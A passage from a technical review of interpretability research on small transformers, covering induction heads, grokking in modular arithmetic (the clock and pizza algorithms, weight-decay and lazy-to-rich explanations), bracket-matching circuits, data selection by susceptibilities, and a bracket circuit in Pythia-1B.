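where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in the overall loss $L$ when only the weights of $C$ vary, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this one token. Imagine making many small random changes to the head's weights. If the changes that do most harm overall also make this token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. If they make it more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably works against it.

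The language model, again the one Hoogland and colleagues had trained, has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues flattened these into a two-dimensional map in which tokens with similar values sit close together. Early in training, tokens of different kinds were mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming, tokens that complete a repeated pattern separated from the rest.

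Researchers had known about that circuit for years, so this tested the method against a known answer. Earlier work by Baker and colleagues had shown, for four seeds, that susceptibilities can also identify which heads belong to the circuit. The maps for the four seeds look similar, even though different heads form the circuit in each. The map may therefore be more useful than a list of heads for predicting what the next training run will produce.

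The map also showed a new group, which the researchers named the spacing fin. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, which helps with laying out code. Nobody had found this ability by circuit analysis, and its mechanism is still unexplained. The ability may be spread over many heads, in which case a search for a small circuit could easily miss it. The spacing fin may also be partly due to the way this model's text is split into tokens, which makes single spaces unusually common.

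### In-context learning can fade

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning stayed at about the same level for the rest of training once induction heads had formed. But in-context learning can also fade as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used synthetic data on which a model could succeed either by using the examples in its input or by remembering the answers in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to memory, while the training loss kept falling. This happened with a range of model sizes and datasets.

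The difference may come from the data, since Olsson's models never saw the same text twice and memorising would have helped them less. Even if an account of the circuit is correct at one checkpoint, the model may not rely on that circuit later. One could tell the two strategies apart by showing a model a familiar item with a new label. The model would give the new label if it uses the examples and the old label if it relies on memory. The two strategies would give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so anyone who watched only the training loss would not notice the switch.

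More than one kind of attention head might support in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compare induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Given "hot, cold; big, small; high", a model should continue with "low". Literal copying can't produce this answer because "low" isn't in the input, but a representation of the task "give the opposite" could.

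Yin and Steinhardt find that the two mechanisms are distinct but correlated, in a set of models that includes GPT-2 and models with up to 6.9 billion weights. A correlation between induction heads and in-context learning in large models might therefore partly reflect the other heads. The measure of in-context learning also matters. Olsson and colleagues measured the average fall in loss over a long text, and much of that fall may come from repeated names and phrases. Induction heads could account for most of the fall and still contribute little when a model learns a new task from a few examples.

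## Grokking: sudden generalisation in modular arithmetic

Most networks get better at new examples while they are learning their training examples. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does little better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets almost all of them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered this in small transformers that had to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables.

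Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo $p$, numbers return to 0 when they reach $p$, like hours on a clock, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 12 comes after 11. It trained on half of the division table and was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

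The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, when the network had only 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data made generalisation take 40–50% longer. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise.

### Adding by rotation

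In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out from its weights and activations that the model adds by placing the numbers around a circle and summing their angles.

The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go round the circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for $a$ and $b$ using two identities from school trigonometry:

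$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, called a logit:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. The network needs no separate step to subtract $p$, because a full turn of the circle returns to the same point.

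For example, when adding 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the number 5 is at $(-0.22, -0.97)$ and 4 is at $(-0.90, -0.43)$. The identities give $(-0.22, 0.97)$, which is the point for 2. But the wrong answers 1 and 3 also score fairly well, at 0.62. A second frequency helps separate them from 2.

| Answer | Score at $k=1$ | Score at $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
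| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With any single frequency, some wrong answer modulo 113 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's score of 1. This transformer used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and no wrong answer scores well at all five.

The evidence for this circuit is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Ablating any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except these frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%.

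### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could use the checkpoints to see when it formed. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly as a mechanism develops.

The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for examples it had memorised. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

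| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs before the network did noticeably better on new pairs. The weights that stored the training examples were still active, and they produced bad answers for pairs the network hadn't seen. Weight decay then removed those weights during cleanup.

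This differs from the delay in forming induction heads, which Singh and colleagues attributed to several parts that are each of little use until the others work. In the addition network, the circuit was already becoming useful, but the memorised answers hid its effect.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Since the circuit grew gradually, the jump in accuracy might be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about sudden gains in larger language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $q^5$, and the average number of wrong digits is $5(1-q)$.

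| $q$ | Whole answer right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but someone who counts only perfect answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smaller models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

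They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had found there came from two all-or-nothing metrics. By a separate numerical criterion, at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers that criterion unusually strict and rejects the claim that emergent abilities disappear. Schaeffer's group did accept that some jumps could be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes this in arguing for continuous measures of what happens inside a model.

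Their argument is about model size, whereas grokking happens over training time. The answer in modular addition is also a single token, so there is no string of digits to get right. But accuracy still has a threshold, because an answer counts as right only when its logit is the highest. Suppose that for some new pair, the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 9 and memorisation gives a wrong answer a logit of 11. If these gradually change to 11 and 9, then, ignoring other answers, the loss on that pair falls steadily from 2.1 to 0.13, while the network's choice switches from wrong to right at a single moment halfway through.

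This can't be the whole explanation, because the test loss in Nanda's experiment also fell suddenly, after the restricted loss had been falling for thousands of epochs. The network's behaviour on new pairs did change quickly, although the circuit behind it had grown slowly.

Some reported cases of grokking result from how accuracy is measured. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a task in which one network learns to imitate the numerical outputs of another. Earlier researchers had counted an output as correct if it was close enough to the target. In a single training run, changing how close the outputs had to be made grokking appear or disappear, although the training and test losses fell together throughout. A delayed fall in test loss is therefore better evidence of grokking than a delayed rise in test accuracy.

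### Why memorisation loses

None of this explains why the network gives up its memorised answers, which already fit the training data perfectly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer this with weight decay, which they write as a penalty added to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|\theta\|$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce $L$ by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. This requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. A circuit that produces large logits from small weights therefore has an advantage, and the group calls such a circuit efficient. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but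 takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

Memorising should get less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has to store every new example, while the generalising circuit already handles them. Suppose memorising adds 0.1 to the squared norm for each example, and the generalising circuit always needs a squared norm of 200. Memorising then needs a smaller squared norm than generalising below 2,000 examples, and a larger one above. Doubling $\gamma$ doubles the penalty for both, so this critical dataset size stays the same. The favoured solution also changed at a critical amount of data in the toy model of superposition, but there the trade-off was between loss and degeneracy.

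To test the idea, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough that nearly all of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between seeds.

They also predicted a new phenomenon, ungrokking, in which a network that already generalises perfectly should go back to memorising if it continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size. As predicted, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The transition was sharp as the subsets got smaller, and it came at the same size for different strengths of weight decay. Experiments on other tasks gave similar results.

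This is strong evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. A description of the finished addition circuit gives no reason to expect that it would disappear.

The evidence for another new phenomenon, semi-grokking, is weaker. If the dataset is close to the critical size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output, so accuracy rises late and only partway. Out of 200 runs, at least 6 clearly showed this pattern, including one that reached 83%. Semi-grokking is consistent with the theory but doesn't strictly follow from it, because one circuit could instead determine the output alone. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

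The theory does not explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly. In their simplified simulation, the researchers set its slower speed by hand. When they gave both circuits the same speed, the delay in generalisation disappeared, and when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, it never took over.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay without weight decay, using a distinction between lazy and rich training. If the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, a network's output for an input $x$ is approximately

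$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

In lazy training, the weights move so little that a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights remains accurate. The gradients of the network's output at the start of training then act as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes. In rich training, the features themselves change.

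Multiplying a network's output by a large number $\alpha$ makes it lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. For example, suppose a model with one weight, $f = \alpha(w^2-1)$, starts at $w = 1$ and has to output 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the weight has to rise to 1.41, and the gradient, $2\alpha w$, grows by 41%. If $\alpha = 100$, the weight only has to rise to 1.005, and the gradient grows by 0.5%.

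A lazy network can fit its training examples using features that are badly suited to the task and don't help with new examples. If it later learns better features, it groks. This requires an intermediate amount of data. To learn a quadratic function of $D$ inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of $D$. With 100 inputs and very roughly 100 to 10,000 examples, the network can therefore generalise, but only after its features change.

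The group could lengthen or remove the delay by changing $\alpha$ alone. This worked for a quadratic function, for images of handwritten digits, and for a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda's group had studied. They also predicted that laziness and weight decay would have opposite effects. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

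*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and related it to the weight norm. On this account, networks with large weights can fit the training data but generalise badly, and the norm takes time to fall to a better level. Kumar's group later argued instead that large starting weights matter because they make a network lazy. They removed grokking on the digits without changing the size of the starting weights.

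*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) analyses the lazy and rich regimes mathematically and gives quantitative bounds. Its conclusions are consistent with Kumar's experiments.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts describe a network that moves from a solution it learns quickly to one that it learns more slowly and that generalises, but they disagree about why. Varma and colleagues argue that the network switches because the second solution gets the same result with a smaller weight norm. Kumar and colleagues, however, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose.

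So grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm. Even the famous division example from 2022 used no weight decay. Varma's group had already acknowledged that such cases make their explanation incomplete, and suggested that gradient descent also favours generalising circuits somewhat. The counterexample is less relevant to networks trained with weight decay, where ungrokking is the best evidence for their theory.

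The rival account is incomplete too. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues call the lazy-to-rich transition "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". The transformer from Nanda's experiment quickly stopped behaving like its linear approximation but grokked only much later. The account also does not obviously explain why a network that has learned good features would abandon them when researchers remove training examples.

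The two accounts may be partly compatible. Kumar's group suggests that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training by continually changing its features. They say this explains why ten times as much weight decay makes networks grok about ten times sooner. But if weight decay instead works by removing the memorised answers, more of it should also make grokking happen sooner, so this result doesn't favour either account.

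The networks in Nanda's experiments did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a likely reason. Computers store numbers with limited precision. Without weight decay, a network that has memorised its data keeps raising its logits until rounding errors stop it from learning. When the researchers used more precise numbers or a modified formula for turning logits into probabilities, networks grokked on the usual tasks without weight decay or a similar constraint. In some settings, weight decay may matter mainly because it keeps the logits small enough for training to continue.

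The role of the weight norm is still unsettled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes it as unclear whether the norm causes delayed generalisation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) supports a version of the norm account in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the memorising and generalising solutions' norms. If the ratio rises from 2 to 4, its logarithm doubles, and so does the predicted delay. Results for modular addition and multiplication fit this pattern.

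The same theory predicts no delay when the memorising solution doesn't have a larger norm than the generalising one. This was the case for sparse parity, and the network generalised as soon as it fitted its training data, as the theory predicts. In this task, the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd or even number of ones. But William Merrill and colleagues saw grokking on sparse parity in 2023, so the outcome must depend on how researchers set up the task.

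### Clocks and pizzas

These theories are about when a network generalises, and they leave open which algorithm it will use. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found at least two. They call the one from Nanda's experiment the clock. The other, the pizza, also places numbers around a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The two algorithms give answer $c$ these scores:

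$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides, their average is close to the centre and its direction is hard to tell. The table shows the right answer's score for four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7, using $k = 1$.

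| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 + 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

A pizza network compensates with circles at other frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. In one network, a single circle gave only 33% accuracy, while three gave 91%. A clock network with three circles got every answer right.

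The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza only needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much of a transformer's attention depended on its input. All the networks reached perfect accuracy, but those with little input-dependent attention usually learned the pizza, and those with more learned the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition required more input-dependent attention.

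Many others did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the group's rather strict test for circular representations.

A theory could correctly predict when each of these networks would generalise without explaining what the network had learned. In modular addition, differences in what the networks learned affect their confidence and how they fail when researchers damage them, but not their answers, since there are only $p^2$ possible questions and the networks get them all right. On a task with unlimited inputs, such differences could affect the answers too.

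How different the clock and pizza are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both approximately implement the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about it. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer, and together they single it out, much as the two frequencies did for 5 + 4. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both compute the same map, from a pair of positions on circles to one position on a circle, through different intermediate steps. These similarities are a good reason to treat the two solutions as related, but a circuit explanation is supposed to describe the intermediate steps.

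Other papers address why training finds these solutions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the circular features from statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and that their starting sizes and alignment determine which one wins. The random seed therefore affects which frequencies the final circuit contains.

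The learning rule also affects how the computation is distributed across neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), different rules led to the same periodic computation, but it was concentrated in a few neurons in some networks and spread across nearly all neurons in others. Switching rules after a network had grokked could change this distribution without changing test accuracy. Lists of the important neurons could thus be quite different for two networks that use the same algorithm.

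### Forecasting the jump

Nanda and colleagues could reconstruct how the circuit grew during a run, but they couldn't predict when the network would generalise. Their measures relied on key frequencies they had identified by studying the finished network, and other runs can use different ones.

According to *ILDR* (2026), the weight norm is easier to measure but usually changes too late to give much warning. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a more promising candidate, spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over different directions. Spectral entropy fell before the network generalised, and the threshold it had to cross varied by less than 3% between seeds, although some runs took nearly three times as long as others. A short pilot run can set the threshold for a new task, and the researchers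 then use a fitted formula to predict the step at which the network will grok.

Such indicators need testing on new runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts for individual runs, with grokking as one test case. It also describes its own spectral indicator, which failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

Researchers can also use knowledge of the circuit to shorten the delay before generalisation. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricted the architecture to suit the periodic structure of modular addition, for instance by limiting how large internal quantities could grow. This greatly shortened the delay and in some cases eliminated it. The approach comes close to design in Biderman's sense, but only for a task whose solution was already known.

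It is less clear how much of this applies to large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, so comparing it with emergent misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning calls for some caution. Varma and colleagues suggest why grokking may be rare. Modular addition has one group of circuits that memorise quickly and another that generalise slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably vary widely in efficiency and speed of development.

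## Bracket matching: circuits and geometry measured on one task

Clock and pizza networks give the same answer to every modular sum. But in bracket matching, two small transformers may use different rules to label every familiar string correctly, then give a new string different labels.

The correct algorithm for checking brackets is simple and well known. It reads the string from left to right and tracks the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The string is properly nested if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several types of bracket, the algorithm also needs a stack, a list of the brackets still open, because each closing bracket must match the most recent one on the list. Researchers therefore know which quantities a correct circuit would compute and can look for them inside a model.

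### Two rules that fit the same strings

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Half the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore label every training string correctly using either the nesting rule or a counting rule that accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, in any order.

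| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | invalid | invalid | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | no |

The researchers kept strings of the third kind out of training and tested the models on 1,000 of them. The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, weight decay, starting weights and order of training data. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

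On the new strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule implies. Another 28 rejected at least 90%, but only three of those rejected them all. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move the share of rejections by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues' claim that models follow one rule or another, rather than lying along a continuum, seems too simple, since by their own criterion 47% of the models never settled near either end.

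No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Most learned to count, but 18 of them, all trained without weight decay, accepted a new string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Checkpoints show that one-layer models that ended up counting often went through a phase in which they seemed to classify new strings by the first bracket. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is a leftover from early training, which the 18 models had learned to override on familiar strings only. They didn't find the circuit behind it, so this remains a hypothesis.

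### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

The models give their answer at an end-of-string token, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head distributes its attention from that token. They call a position a violation if the depth there is below zero. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. Some heads separate violations from other positions perfectly on most strings, attending either more to every violation than to any other position, or less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions.

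They expected a model with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. About a third of the models that behaved this way had no hierarchical head, so the test missed them.

The group also compared several ways of predicting the rule for models not used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

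| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained models with the same settings can predict a model's rule better without examining its internals. Attention becomes useful when the combination of depth and weight decay is new. Simple statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predict slightly better than hierarchical heads, so successful prediction is weak evidence that the researchers knew what the heads were for.

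They repeated the exercise with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would instead produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fitted the training sentences. A head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences was a fairly good sign that a model would handle new sentences correctly. Of the models with such a head, 76% handled the new sentences correctly, and 85% of the models that handled them correctly had such a head. The models all had the same architecture and training settings, so these could not be used to tell which rule each model had learned.

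### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all the tokens available to it, then measured how the models treated the new strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last bracket is itself a violation; otherwise they attend more to the other positions. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads reject fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads help find violations. But it made models with sign-matching heads reject more, so those heads' attention had been suppressing the rule.

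Every new string ends at a depth of zero, so a sign-matching head attends mostly to the positions that look fine. This may push the model towards accepting the string. The researchers conjecture that such heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. Either way, models that learn the rule would tend to have these heads, even though the heads don't help them apply it.

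This result depends on how the heads are classified. The researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings for the ablation, but by their behaviour on familiar strings for the predictions. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The question-forming models are a clearer example of prediction without causal support, because ablating the heads that predicted the correct rule changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

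Testing the heads only on familiar strings would also have been misleading. On these strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but fail on others.

A model can also follow the nesting rule without any telling attention pattern. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showed that a transformer can balance brackets with completely uniform attention. One way to do it takes two layers. Count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At every position, a head in the first layer averages the values so far, and the average is negative exactly where the depth is negative. The MLP marks those positions with a 1, and a head in the second layer averages the marks.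 For `())(`, the calculation goes like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Average so far | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The marks average 1/4, and any average above zero means the string contains a violation. Neither head gives the third bracket special attention, so someone who looked only at attention patterns would see no sign of the rule. This may be how some of the nesting models without a hierarchical head work.

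### Choosing data to change the rule

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) went beyond predicting which rule a model has learned. They tried to make a model learn the rule they wanted by using geometric measurements to choose its training data.

Their starting point is Watanabe's free energy. When two solutions have the same training loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC, the measure of how tightly the data pin down the weights. Leaving out smaller terms, the odds are

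$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in the LLC gives odds of 100 to 1, and a difference of 1 gives 10,000 to 1. Since the LLC depends on the data, someone who wants solution A could look for data that raise the LLC of solution B.

Susceptibilities, which Wang's group had used to map how a language model's heads respond to different tokens, can help to find such data. They also give the rate at which a measurement of the model changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. For small changes,

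$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in the examples' weights, $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the measurements, and $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities. The second equation starts from a target change in the measurements and uses the pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ to find the smallest change to the data that comes as close as possible to producing it.

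Suppose that one more unit of string P raises the LLC of the nesting solution by 3 and that of the counting solution by 1, while one more unit of string Q raises them by 1 and 3 respectively. Removing half a unit of P and adding half a unit of Q then lowers the nesting solution's LLC by 1 and raises the counting solution's by 1. In general, strings that raise the unwanted solution's LLC more than the wanted solution's should get more weight.

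Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 of the models from Li's study and found two useful kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end, and should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, have two brackets too many of one kind, and their running count of opening minus closing brackets is below zero for most of their length. They should raise the LLC of the counting solution. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data doesn't show the model how to classify the ambiguous ones.

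They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data and measured how the changes in the data affected the LLCs of 15 existing models.

| Training data | LLC of nesting models | LLC of counting models | New strings rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| With more almost nested strings | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.4% |
| With more almost equal strings | fell a lot | fell less | 49.7% |

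The almost nested strings worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The almost equal strings were meant to make counting more complex. They made nesting simpler instead, which still moved the models in the intended direction. Both results support the idea that the relative LLCs affect which rule training produces, but the second result is evidence against the formula for choosing data. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the formula, which assumes tiny changes.

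The method also controlled one rule better than the other. Most models trained on the original data already learned to count, and the method made this certain. It was still far from reliable at producing the nesting rule, which one would presumably want in a bracket checker. The experiment compared the method only with the original data, so it doesn't show whether someone could have done as well by choosing strings intuitively. Even so, it comes close to what Biderman and colleagues call design.

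Wang and Murfet also tried the method on induction heads, in the small two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland's group had mapped. They looked for combinations of tokens and heads that vary together in the table of susceptibilities. The second strongest combination linked the induction heads to tokens that complete a repeated phrase. They then trained new models with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four models for each setting.

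With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. This is unsurprising, since nothing rewarded the model for continuing repeated phrases. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made induction heads form earlier and match patterns more strongly. The unmodified models usually had one induction head, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The experiment adds a way to pick out the relevant tokens from measurements of the heads, although earlier work had already identified what this combination represented. Suppressing repeated phrases also changed how heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

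The researchers changed the data by hand in two further tests. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the spacing fin, the group of space tokens on the earlier map of this model. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a similar fin for those brackets.

### A circuit and its geometry in Pythia-1B

These models have at most about 19 million weights. Ji and colleagues extended the comparison to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. It has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

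The model received strings with four types of bracket. After `( [ ] {`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`. At the end of training, the model's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. This figure understates its ability, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, and an opening bracket was usually allowed there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

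The researchers first identified a circuit of 26 components by ablation, patching and similar methods, without using any geometry.

| Components | Role |
|---|---|
| Layer 0: the MLP and all eight heads | encode each bracket |
| Layers 1–5: the MLPs and three heads | update the stack |
| Layers 7, 9 and 14: five heads | read which type has to close next |
| Layer 11: the MLP | turn the type into a closing bracket |
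| Layers 13–15: the MLPs | shape the final prediction |

To check the second row, they removed the directions in those components' outputs that represent the stack. Accuracy on strings they had not used to find the directions fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. This is good evidence that the model uses the stack. Reading a quantity from a model's activity is much weaker evidence, because a linear formula could read the depth quite accurately from layer 2 before training began.

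An ablation changes a component's output, while the geometric measurement, an LLC estimate, changes its weights. Researchers can judge both by how far the model's predictions move. Changing a component's weights affects the rest of the model only through the component's output, so patching that altered output into the original model gives exactly the same predictions. The circuit and geometric descriptions therefore both depend on what Ji and colleagues call the response map, the function from a component's weights to the model's predictions on given inputs and under given interventions.

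Close to the trained weights, the response map is summed up by the Fisher information, a matrix $F$ that describes how sharply the predictions change in each direction:

$$K(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F u$$

Here $u$ is a small change to the component's weights and $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new predictions are from the original ones. One can summarise the matrix in two ways. The Fisher trace adds up the curvature in every direction, so it reflects the total effect of small random changes. The large-temperature count estimates how many directions the predictions constrain:

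$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

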